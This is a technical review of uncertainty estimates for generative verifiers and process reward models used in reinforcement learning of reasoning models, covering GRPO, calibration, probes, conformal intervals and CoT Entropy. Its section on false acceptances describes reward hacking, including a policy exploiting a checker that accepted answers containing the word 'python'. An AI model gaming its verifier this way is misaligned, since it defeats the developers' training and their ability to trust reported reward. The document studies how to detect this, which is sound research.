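# Uncertainty estimates for generative verifiers and process reward models in reasoning training

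## How verifiers reward reasoning, and what a confidence figure is for

Reinforcement learning is a standard way of teaching a language model to reason. The model being trained, called the policy, writes many attempts at a problem. A verifier scores each attempt, and training then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier may be a short program that compares the final answer with an answer key, or another language model that reads and judges the solution. A language model's judgements are sometimes wrong, and thousands of updates will push the policy towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. An uncertainty estimate adds a confidence figure to each score, indicating how much to trust it. If that figure drops on the errors the policy is learning to exploit, it can be used to detect or limit the exploitation.

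### One problem, four attempts

This section borrows a grade-school word problem from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024). Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He takes Netflix for 10 dollars, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost 10 dollars each with 20% off for buying both. The pair costs 16 dollars, so his new bill is 26 dollars and he saves 34. Overlooking the word "each" leads to a wrong solution, in which the pair costs 8 dollars and he saves 42.

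In training, the policy samples a group of complete solutions to this one question. Each solution is a rollout. Suppose there are four, of which one reaches 34 and three reach something else, and a checker holding the answer key gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, converts each reward into an advantage:

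Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + δ)

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, while a clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference model limit the size of the change. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need the second network, roughly the policy's size, that the older algorithm PPO uses to supply one.

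The exact figures depend on convention. According to *OR Else* (2026), the estimate varies with group size, the diversity of the rewards and how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root gives +1.5 and −0.5 for the same group. With the 64 samples per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, the two conventions give almost the same result.

Only reward differences within the group affect the advantages. If all four rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the spread enlarges advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The effect can be severe when the verifier gives fractional scores. Scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 become advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41,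 provided δ is tiny, whereas two right and two wrong answers yield only +1 and −1. So a difference in the second decimal place, which may be pure noise, can change the policy more than a real difference in correctness, and the formula makes no adjustment for a verifier that cannot tell the four solutions apart.

### Kinds of verifier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies verifiers as symbolic, learned or hybrid. Answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers are symbolic, while reward models are learned. A hybrid might run unit tests first and then use a model to judge style or safety.

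Symbolic verifiers take little compute and are predictable, but they are far from infallible. A string-matching checker may reject "0.5" when the key reads "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically equivalent to the key. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting a wrong program when no test exposes its fault.

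One kind of learned verifier, the discriminative reward model, is a classifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions. It takes a problem and a solution as input and outputs a single number between 0 and 1, without an explanation. A generative verifier writes a critique and then a verdict, "Yes" or "No", and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Because critiques of the same solution can differ, Zhang and colleagues sample 32 of them and average the scores. A judge works the same way but is prompted for the task rather than trained for it.

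The discriminative model gave the wrong solution to Tim's problem a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier gave it 0.0015. The second example was a line equation with an algebra mistake. The discriminative model scored it 0.827 and the generative verifier scored it 0.438, which is correctly below 0.5, but not by much.

Generative verifiers matter most where no answer key exists, as with proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a proof-writing model trained with a generative verifier as its reward model. The verification pipeline in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it. By July 2026 it had scored 82.1 out of 100 on the benchmark's main measure of proof grading, well above a GPT-5.5 baseline. Although it is a strong grader, it still makes plenty of mistakes that a policy could find during training.

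A process reward model (PRM), whether discriminative or generative, scores each step of a solution, but "step score" can mean two different things. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo et al., 2025) uses it to mean the probability that the step contains no error, given the question and the steps so far. Other PRMs estimate the probability that a solution continued from that step will reach the right answer. To make training labels for these PRMs, developers sample N continuations from a step and count the K that succeed. A correct first step on a very hard problem should score near 1 under the first definition but might score 0.2 under the second.

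*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that mixing the two is harmful. On a test of finding the first wrong step, a PRM trained on 860,000 solutions labelled using continuations averaged 40.1, compared with 56.5 for one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples.

### From step scores to one reward

A training algorithm or a selection procedure needs a rule for combining step scores. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) lists three common ones: take the last step's score, the product of all scores, or the minimum. A fourth rule, traditional in reinforcement learning, is to add up the rewards. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) emphasizes that the choice of rule is a separate component, since identical step scores can produce different rankings. Three invented solutions show how much the rules' results can differ.

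| Solution | Step scores | Last | Product | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | three steps at 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.73** | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| B | five steps at 0.98, the third of six at 0.60 | **0.98** | 0.54 | 0.60 | 5.5 |
| C | twelve steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.54 | **0.95** | **11.4** |

Multiplying the step scores penalises length, so C ranks below A even though every step in C scores higher. Using only the last step's score leaves out the weak third step in B. The sum favours C mainly because C has twelve steps.

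The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, a product or a minimum makes sense, because one wrong step invalidates a derivation. If each is a forecast of eventual success, the last forecast already accounts for the earlier steps, so multiplying the forecasts counts the same evidence repeatedly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a matching pattern when PRMs pick the best of eight solutions. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, while the product and the minimum did better for those trained on human or model judgements of each step. The gaps can be small, as with the PRM in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, where the averages for the last score and the product were within about one percentage point of each other on the reported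 models.

How step rewards are combined matters more in training. The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalises all the step rewards in a group and gives each token the sum of those still to come. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Summation* that the range of this sum grows with the number of steps, whereas a minimum stays within the range of a single score. In their experiments, training collapsed almost immediately with the sum and was much more stable with the minimum.

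### False acceptance, false rejection and reward hacking

The four attempts at Tim's problem show how false acceptances, which reward incorrect solutions, do different harm from false rejections, which deny reward to correct ones. If the checker wrongly rejects the only correct rollout, all four rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If it wrongly accepts one of the 42s, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The correct rollout's advantage falls from +1.73 to +1 and that of the accepted wrong one rises from −0.58 to +1, so the update reinforces the misreading as strongly as the right answer.

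Gupta and Joshi put this in general terms. Let ρ⁺ be the share of incorrect solutions that a verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct solutions that it rejects. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct solution then earns more than an incorrect one by, on average,

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Subtracting the group's mean removes any constant bonus, so J measures how much of the learning signal remains. In one cited study of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. A language-model verifier on the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. If the errors fall at random, training with the second verifier should be slower but still move the model in the right direction.

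A policy can exploit a verifier's error when it can learn to produce whatever triggers that error. Gupta and Joshi contrast two experiments. In one, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% on the test set, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In the other, a checker for arithmetic tasks gave false acceptances tied to the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A modest error rate is therefore not reassuring if the errors all share a trigger that the policy can learn to produce.

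The result is reward hacking, where reward keeps rising while true performance stalls or falls. The reward curve looks healthy throughout, so detecting the problem requires a trusted check, which is a measure of correctness used only for auditing and kept out of the reward. That check also needs a definition of "correct", because a right answer reached through faulty steps is a success by one standard and a false acceptance by another. On test cases of this kind, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* found that every openly released PRM it examined, except its own two, detected the faulty step less than half the time.

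### What a second number adds

A verifier's score already carries some information about confidence. If the score is the probability of "Yes", then 0.0015 is a confident rejection and 0.438 an uncertain one. Confidence in the verdict is the larger of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A low score therefore doesn't mean low confidence, and a confident "No" can be as useful as a confident "Yes".

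But a single score cannot also show how much evidence supports it. Suppose 3 of 4 sampled continuations from one step reach the right answer, and 12 of 16 from another step do. Both steps score 0.75. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the standard calculation for such counts. The belief about the true success rate starts as a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1, with parameters a and b. After K successes in N trials, it becomes Beta(a + K, b + N − K). With a flat starting curve (a = b = 1), the probability that the true rate is below one half is 19% for the first step and 2.5% for the second.

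Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to PRM training in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*. The usual method treats K/N, the fraction of sampled continuations that succeed, as an exact target, even though sampling again could give a different K. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 0.75, the fraction is typically off by about 0.15 in either direction. They propose a PRM that outputs both a success probability and a measure of how tightly its predicted distribution clusters around that probability.

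With that second number, whoever runs the training can treat the two steps differently, which they couldn't do with 0.75 alone. They can shrink the reward on the thinly supported step, leave that step out of the update, sample more continuations, or send the solution to a trusted check.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. More data or ability could reduce epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that each have the answers "head" or "tail": how a coin will land, and what "kichwa" means in Swahili. A person might put 50% on each answer in both cases, but looking in a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

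The step that scores 0.75 involves both kinds of uncertainty. The policy samples at random, so even someone who knew the exact success rate could not say whether the next continuation would succeed. This uncertainty is aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether the rate is 0.6 or 0.9 is epistemic, and more sampling reduces it. Whether a line of algebra is correct involves hardly any chance, so a verifier's uncertainty about it mostly reflects the verifier's own limits, unless the problem is ambiguous or the labels are noisy.

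*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that report uncertainty, gives the usual way of separating the parts:

total uncertainty H(Y | X) = epistemic part I(Y; θ) + aleatoric part E[H(Y | X, θ)]

X is the case, Y is the label and θ is the model's parameters. H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (an even split). I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. In practice, one trains several versions of the verifier and compares them. If two versions both assign 0.5 to "correct", the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one assigns 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total still 1 bit, but each version's own entropy is only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the versions and count as epistemic.

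In a third case, both versions assign 0.99 to a step that is wrong. The calculation then returns almost no uncertainty of either kind. It measures disagreement among the versions, so it cannot detect a mistake they share. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count as epistemic both doubt about which model of a given type fits best and doubt about whether that type of model is suitable at all. Several copies of one architecture trained on the same data can reveal the first kind of doubt but will often miss the second. An exploitable error may well be one that the versions share, so it is unclear whether an uncertainty figure would reflect it.

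### How to test a confidence figure

A verifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error. It groups verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages those gaps, weighted by bin size.

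AUROC measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A confidence signal can rank verdicts well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. For example, a verifier might give seven right verdicts and three wrong ones, with a confidence of 0.99 on each right verdict and 0.95 on each wrong one. Every right verdict ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But with bins a tenth wide, all ten verdicts fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.978 and only 70% are right. The calibration error is 0.28, which is very poor. A second verifier that assigned 0.70 to all ten verdicts would have a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence would match its average accuracy without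 helping to identify the three mistakes.

Which failure matters depends on how the confidence will be used. Discarding the least reliable tenth of verdicts requires only that confidence rank them correctly. Multiplying a reward by the confidence also requires calibrated values, since the first verifier would cut the reward for its wrong verdicts by only 5%. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking, because rescaling confidence with labelled examples preserves the order of the verdicts, while no rescaling can make a constant confidence rank them.

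Rejection curves come closest to how confidence figures are used in practice. To draw one, we drop the least confident verdicts, measure performance on the rest, and repeat with more dropped. In the example, dropping the three least confident verdicts raises the first verifier's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the second's stays at about 70%, averaged over the possible choices of three.

Accuracy can mislead here because most steps in most solutions are correct. Ye and colleagues tested a judge on 1,152 steps, of which 129 (11.2%) contained errors. Labelling every step correct scores 88.9% accuracy on that set but finds no errors. Their judge scored lower, at 83.8% when it answered directly and 77.4% when it reasoned first. Ye and colleagues therefore used F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that are wrong with the share of wrong steps that are flagged. F1 is 0 for labelling every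 step correct, 0.352 for the direct judge and 0.400 for the reasoning judge. Their rejection curve reports F1 on the most confident 60% of steps, then on larger shares up to the full set. The area under a precision-recall curve, another common measure, can also mislead because a random signal scores about 0.79 when the task is to identify correct verdicts and 78.6% of verdicts are correct.

All these tests average over a fixed collection of solutions, and *RewardUQ* deliberately does not train a policy on the rewards. Such averages can hide the errors that matter most in training. If 100 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, five of those might be false acceptances that share a trigger and have the highest confidence of all. Those five can add at most 0.005 to the calibration error and lower the AUROC by at most 0.05. But a policy that learns the trigger can make such solutions most of the verifier's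 input.

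## Reading confidence from a single verdict

One call to a judge can yield several confidence estimates. The judge assigns a probability to the word it gives as its verdict, and it can add a percentage if the prompt asks for one. Its internal activations may differ between right and wrong verdicts, and its critique may contain hedges or contradictions. Methods based on these four signals need different kinds of access to the judge and different amounts of labelled data, meaning verdicts that someone has already checked.

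| Method | Access to the judge | Labelled verdicts | Extra work per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | token probabilities | none, except to calibrate | almost none |
| Stated confidence | text only | none, except to calibrate | a few output tokens |
| Probe on activations | internal activations | thousands | a weighted sum |
| Critique features | text only | hundreds | parsing, or a small second model |

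### The probability of the verdict token

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, turn these into a score by comparing only the two verdicts:

p(yes) = Q(yes) / (Q(yes) + Q(no))

Q(yes) is the total probability of all tokens that express "yes", and Q(no) is the same for "no". If each verdict has a single token, p(yes) depends only on the gap between the two tokens' raw scores, or logits. When "yes" leads by 2, p(yes) is 0.88, and when it leads by 7, p(yes) is 0.999.

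The formula ignores everything else the judge might have written. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.006, "no" has 0.002, and the remaining 0.992 belongs to words that would begin an explanation. Then p(yes) is 0.75, even though the judge had only a 0.8% chance of opening with a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the answer pairs they compared, against under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Forcing a verdict on those pairs mostly returned whichever answer came first. Swapping the order flipped 89.7% of the forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% of the verdicts read after the judge had finished writing. Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so an accuracy test would usually not reveal the problem. Measuring how often the judge opens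 with a verdict token takes one pass through the model and no labels.

Gulati and Wunder tested p(yes) on grade-school math problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters judged their own solutions without writing a critique. AUROC was about 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B on both datasets and 0.82 to 0.87 for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

These AUROCs measure whether correct solutions get a higher p(yes) than incorrect ones, not whether right verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. For example, a judge might give a p(yes) of 0.9 to nine correct solutions and one incorrect one, and 0.1 to nine incorrect solutions and one correct one. Its AUROC is 0.90 for separating correct from incorrect solutions but 0.5 for separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, because its confidence in every verdict, "yes" or "no", is 0.9.

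### How a critique can hide doubt

If the judge writes a critique first, the probability of the verdict token depends on that critique. Once a critique of Tim's cable problem has concluded that the pair of services costs 16 dollars and the solution is therefore wrong, "No" follows almost automatically. The judge might still have been quite likely to write an approving critique instead. The overall probability of "yes" is a sum over all the critiques c that it could have written:

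p(yes | solution) = Σ p(c | solution) × p(yes | c, solution)

Suppose 70% of a judge's critiques approve the solution and make "yes" 99% likely, while 30% reject it and make "yes" 1% likely. The probability of "yes" averaged over critiques is about 0.70, but a single call returns either 0.99 or 0.01. Almost all the uncertainty comes from which critique the judge writes, so estimating it requires sampling several critiques.

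A judge can also express doubt in its critique and then leave it out of the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested this in fact-checking, with no mathematics or code. In one experiment, judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, and they could answer "conflicting". GPT-5.6 Terra took one side on 27 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. For 18 of them, it had listed evidence for the other side.

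*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) measured the effect on token probabilities, using judges that wrote an analysis and a verdict in JSON. With GPT-4.1-mini, at least 99.4% of the verdict-token probabilities were above 0.999. Probabilities this close together can still rank verdicts correctly, but these ranked them poorly. AUROC for separating right from wrong verdicts was 0.37 on news summaries, 0.52 on claims about Wikipedia articles and 0.51 on scientific claims. It is unclear how much of this came from the analysis and how much from the JSON format.

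For Qwen3.5 judges with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.49. At the lower end, the judge gave noticeably higher confidence to its errors than to its correct verdicts. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.32 into 0.68, but a developer would need labelled verdicts to know to do so. The direction also varies by task. On a company's internal checks of generated text about jobs and applicants, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities had AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.995.

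A developer could avoid the problem by dropping the critique, but some judges perform worse without it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, in general comparisons of answers, removing the critique worsened Qwen3-30B's consistency by 52% on a hard set, while DeepSeek-V3 had no comparable decline.

### Confidence that the judge states

The simplest method is to ask the judge to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works even when a provider hides token probabilities. Qi and colleagues note that, as of March 2026, Anthropic provided none for its Claude models, and OpenAI hid them for its reasoning models whenever reasoning was on.

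Confidence estimates for a judge's verdicts are usually too high. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 63% of the time, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 26 percentage points. The error was 34 points for its token probability and 35 for the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed. Stated confidence was the best calibrated of the three for this judge, but it was still far too high to use as a probability.

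Across all 14 judges, the calibration error of stated confidence ranged from 12 to 74 points. For the eight judges with available token probabilities, the calibration error of those probabilities was 7 points for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 34 to 66 points for the other seven. Writing a critique first cannot explain all the overconfidence, because the prompt for stated confidence asked for the verdict and the number before the explanation. These results pool the four subjects, so they don't show whether judges are more overconfident in mathematics or code than elsewhere.

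Rescaling would not help when right and wrong verdicts have nearly the same confidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, the average confidence of a three-judge panel was 0.933 on 78 correct verdicts and 0.902 on 28 wrong ones. No threshold tested in the paper removed the errors without also discarding many correct verdicts.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small model that predicts whether a verdict is right from the judge's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, had judges compare two answers, voice any uncertainty in their reasoning and then give a verdict. Their probe takes the activations at the last token from a middle layer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the Brier score:

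Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training used 4,000 labelled verdicts, half on questions with correct answers and half on human preferences, and did not change the judge.

The tests included mathematics and code. For six judges based on Llama and Qwen models, the probe's calibration error on MATH was 0.02 to 0.05, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for stated confidence. On MBPP-Plus, a set of short programming tasks, the probe's error was 0.04 to 0.06, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for stated confidence. The probe did worse when judges were nearly always right. For instance, GPT-OSS-20B was 95% accurate on MATH, and its stated confidence had an error of only 0.01, while the probe's error was 0.08.

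The gain in ranking was much smaller. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, compared with 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence. The probe scored higher for six of the seven judges, but by less than 0.02 for five of those six. The low calibration errors on code are therefore weak evidence. The Llama 8B judge was right on about 51% of the programming pairs, so a constant confidence of 0.51 would also have had a low calibration error there.

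Gulati and Wunder trained a somewhat larger probe to predict whether the solution, rather than the verdict, was correct. It uses a small neural network that reads 32 of the judge's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text. They flagged the 5% of solutions with the lowest scores, as a developer who could check only a few might do. The probe caught more errors than p(yes) for all three models on both mathematics sets. The gain was largest for Gemma on GSM8K, where the probe caught 49% of all errors, compared with 26% for p(yes). For Qwen on MATH, the figures were 17% and 16%.

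Most of this advantage vanished when the probe was trained on one set and used on the other. AUROC fell by between 0.04 and 0.27, and plain p(yes) did better in five of six cases. The model's numerical precision and the length limit on solutions changed along with the problems, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. But a policy's solutions also change during training, so a probe fitted at the start may not stay accurate.

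Gulati and Wunder also warn that a probe could score well in training by tracking the judge's verdict instead of actual correctness, since the two usually agree. Such a probe would assign high confidence to the false acceptances that a developer most wants to find.

### Features of the written critique

VERDI, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, looks for signs of trouble in the critique itself. The judge breaks a text into claims, checks each against a source document and gives a verdict. VERDI then computes three measures:

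- **Step-verdict alignment:** the share of the critique's intermediate conclusions that agree with the final verdict.
- **Claim-level margin:** the share of claims on the majority side, so that 1 means unanimous and 0.5 an even split.
- **Evidence grounding:** the share of quoted passages that really appear in the source, weighted by length.

A logistic regression combines these with simpler counts, such as the critique's length and its number of hedging words. It needs labelled verdicts for fitting but no further calls to the judge. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, AUROC was 0.72 on summaries, 0.74 on Wikipedia claims and 0.91 on scientific claims. With the Qwen3.5 judges it was 0.56 to 0.70, which is better than their token probabilities but still modest. Much of the performance came from the simple counts, which reached 0.84 alone on the company's internal data and 0.83 with the other measures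 added.

A critique can also be consistent and wrong. On Wikipedia claims, 59% of the judge's errors had a step-verdict alignment of at least 0.8, so those critiques contained little sign of the error.

All of VERDI's tests concern factual claims or written text, and step-verdict alignment would need to change for mathematics. If a critique approves nine steps of a proof and finds a real error in the tenth, the right verdict is "No", but only one of the critique's ten conclusions agrees with it, so the alignment is 0.1. A version for proofs would have to count one failed step as full support for rejection.

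### What a conformal interval guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a range around the judge's score instead of a single confidence figure. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied nine versions of it to judges that rate text from 1 to 5. In the simplest version, a developer collects n cases with human ratings and records how far the judge's rating was from the human one in each. To cover the human rating 90% of the time, the developer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest. If that error is 1.2, a new rating of 4 gets a range from 2.8 to 5.2, with the upper end cut to 5 because the scale stops there.

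With a permitted miss rate of α, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the human rating lies in the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

In the example, the interval contains the human rating between 90% and 91% of the time. This coverage guarantee holds for any judge, however poor, because larger errors produce wider intervals. The guarantee assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Training a policy breaks this assumption because the policy's later solutions differ systematically from those used to set the interval.

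The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. If a tenth of all solutions share a trigger that fools the judge, the intervals could miss every one of them and still achieve 90% coverage.

The simplest version gives every case the same margin, so it cannot identify doubtful ratings. Most versions Sheng and colleagues tested vary the interval's width using the logits of all five possible ratings. With GPT-4o mini rating the factual consistency of summaries, one method produced intervals 0.69 points wide that covered 91% of human ratings. On GSM8K solutions, the same method's intervals were 2.15 points wide and covered 85%. Another method covered 96%, but its intervals were 3.53 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points. The GSM8K set had only about 200 solutions, half of them used for calibration, which may explain part of the shortfall. The ratings also concerned the overall quality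 of the reasoning, not whether the answer was correct, and the study included no coding tasks.

For a yes-or-no verdict, conformal prediction returns a set containing "yes", "no" or both. A set containing both means the judge's output is not enough to choose one answer at the chosen error rate.

### Scoring millions of rollouts

At this scale, writing the critique takes by far the most compute. *SLMJury* (2026) capped quick verdicts at 10 tokens and reasoned ones at 8,192. For a million rollouts, quick verdicts would therefore take at most 10 million output tokens, and reasoned ones at most 8.2 billion. Token probability is the natural measure of confidence for quick verdicts, provided the judge reliably opens with its verdict. Models that always reason first can't be used this way, because they use up all 10 tokens before reaching a verdict. As a compromise, *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue,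 Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples several quick answers and writes out the reasoning only if they disagree. About 58% of its benchmark samples needed no written reasoning.

If the training run already generates critiques, probes and critique features add little compute. A probe avoids the ten calls per rollout that Radharapu and colleagues used for their sampling baselines, but it requires a judge whose activations the developer can read. Simple text matching can extract VERDI's features with almost no compute. The small language model that Qi and colleagues offer as an alternative takes up to two seconds per critique on an ordinary processor. A million critiques would therefore take up to about 23 processor-days, though a developer can spread the work across machines.

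Stated confidence is mainly useful when the judge is available only through a provider that returns only text. The stated values tend to cluster near the top of the scale, so they may barely distinguish the rollouts in a group.

Probes, critique features and conformal intervals all need fresh labels as the policy changes. Relabelling 4,000 verdicts, the number Radharapu and colleagues used for training, would mean checking 0.4% of a million rollouts. An answer key or a test suite makes this easy for many mathematics and coding problems, but an expert may have to read each proof.

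## Sampling several verdicts and measuring how far they agree

Because a judge's verdict follows from whichever critique it happened to write, a single call can hide most of its doubt. Sampling several critiques of the same step brings that doubt out. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the judge the problem, the solution so far and the step under review. Sample N critiques at a high temperature, a setting that adds randomness to the choice of each token, so that the critiques differ.
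2. Group the critiques by verdict.
3. Average the probability of "error" over the N critiques to get p.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If three critiques out of ten find an error and seven do not, p is 0.3 and the entropy is 0.88 bits. A 5 to 5 split gives the maximum of 1 bit, and a unanimous vote gives 0. These figures count each verdict as a full vote. Weighting each verdict by its token probability would barely change the result if every verdict token had a probability of 0.99, since p would be 0.304 and the entropy 0.89 bits.

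Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a judge's uncertainty. A judge that finds an error in one critique out of ten, on average, will still approve the step in all ten samples 35% of the time, so an entropy of 0 does not rule out uncertainty. Ten votes can also produce only six different entropies (0, 0.47, 0.72, 0.88, 0.97 and 1 bit), which leaves many steps tied.

### CoT Entropy

The method comes from semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used to find wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, they sampled several answers to a question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing and computed the entropy over the groups, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. Over 30 combinations of model and task, the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790,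 compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treated each wording as a separate answer.

Verdicts are easier to group than answers, since there are only two. Ye and colleagues adapted the idea to step-by-step verification and named it CoT Entropy, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers:

CoTE(x) = −Σₑ [Σ_c p(e | x, c) p(c | x)] log [Σ_c p(e | x, c) p(c | x)]

Here x consists of the instructions, the question and the steps up to the one under review, c is a critique, and e is the verdict ("error" or "no error"). Each bracket is the probability of one verdict averaged over critiques, with each critique weighted by its probability. Sampling applies these weights automatically, because more probable critiques are drawn more often.

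The judge in their experiment was Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model. The 1,152 steps, 11.2% of them wrong, came from 150 test questions in PRM800K, a collection of human labels on GPT-4's solutions to competition problems. For each step, one critique at a temperature of 0.1 supplied the verdict, and ten at a temperature of 1.0 supplied the uncertainty. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and compared CoT Entropy with these baselines:

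| Method | Basis of the uncertainty score | AUROC | Area under F1 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random number | 0.521 | 0.279 |
| Naive entropy | token probabilities of the whole outputs, adjusted for length | 0.408 | 0.265 |
| P(True) | the judge's probability that its own verdict is true, given ten alternatives | 0.329 | 0.302 |
| SEU with MiniLM | how much the outputs differ in meaning, according to a small embedding model | 0.661 | 0.304 |
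| SEU with NV-Embed | the same, with a stronger embedding model | 0.616 | 0.330 |
| CoT Entropy | average verdict probabilities | **0.680** | **0.348** |

Ye and colleagues also tested a version of CoT Entropy that counts votes and ignores the verdict tokens' probabilities. It was worse than the full version at picking out reliable verdicts, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had found little difference between the corresponding versions of semantic entropy.

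CoT Entropy's lead over the best embedding method is 0.019, about the size of the standard deviation across seeds (0.017 for CoT Entropy and 0.029 for MiniLM). All five runs used the same 150 questions, so the lead might not hold on others. The advantage over P(True) is much clearer, since P(True)'s AUROC of 0.329 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The last column of the table gives the area under the F1 curve as one discards the least certain steps, from 100% of steps kept to 30%. Dividing each area by 0.7, the width of that range, gives an average F1 of about 0.50 for CoT Entropy and 0.40 for random discarding. Filtering therefore helps, but the judge remains poor at finding errors even on the steps where it is most consistent.

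The judge's F1 of 0.400 and accuracy of 77.4% on the full set imply that it caught about 87 of the 129 faulty steps, missed about 42 and wrongly flagged about 218 sound ones. False rejections therefore made up about 84% of its mistakes and largely determine the AUROC. CoT Entropy could have scored 0.680 overall by reaching 0.71 on the false rejections, even if it ranked the false acceptances no better than chance. False acceptances are the errors that a policy can exploit, so a builder should compute AUROC separately for accepted and rejected steps.

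Ye and colleagues did not train a policy with the signal, and left its use against reward hacking in reinforcement learning to future work. The compute required would be an obstacle, since their solutions averaged 7.7 steps and ten critiques per step would mean an average of 77 critiques per rollout.

### What variation between critiques measures

The usual way of splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts compares several versions of a model. Ye and colleagues instead compared critiques from a single judge:

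epistemic part I(E; c) = total H(E) − aleatoric part E_c[H(E | c)]

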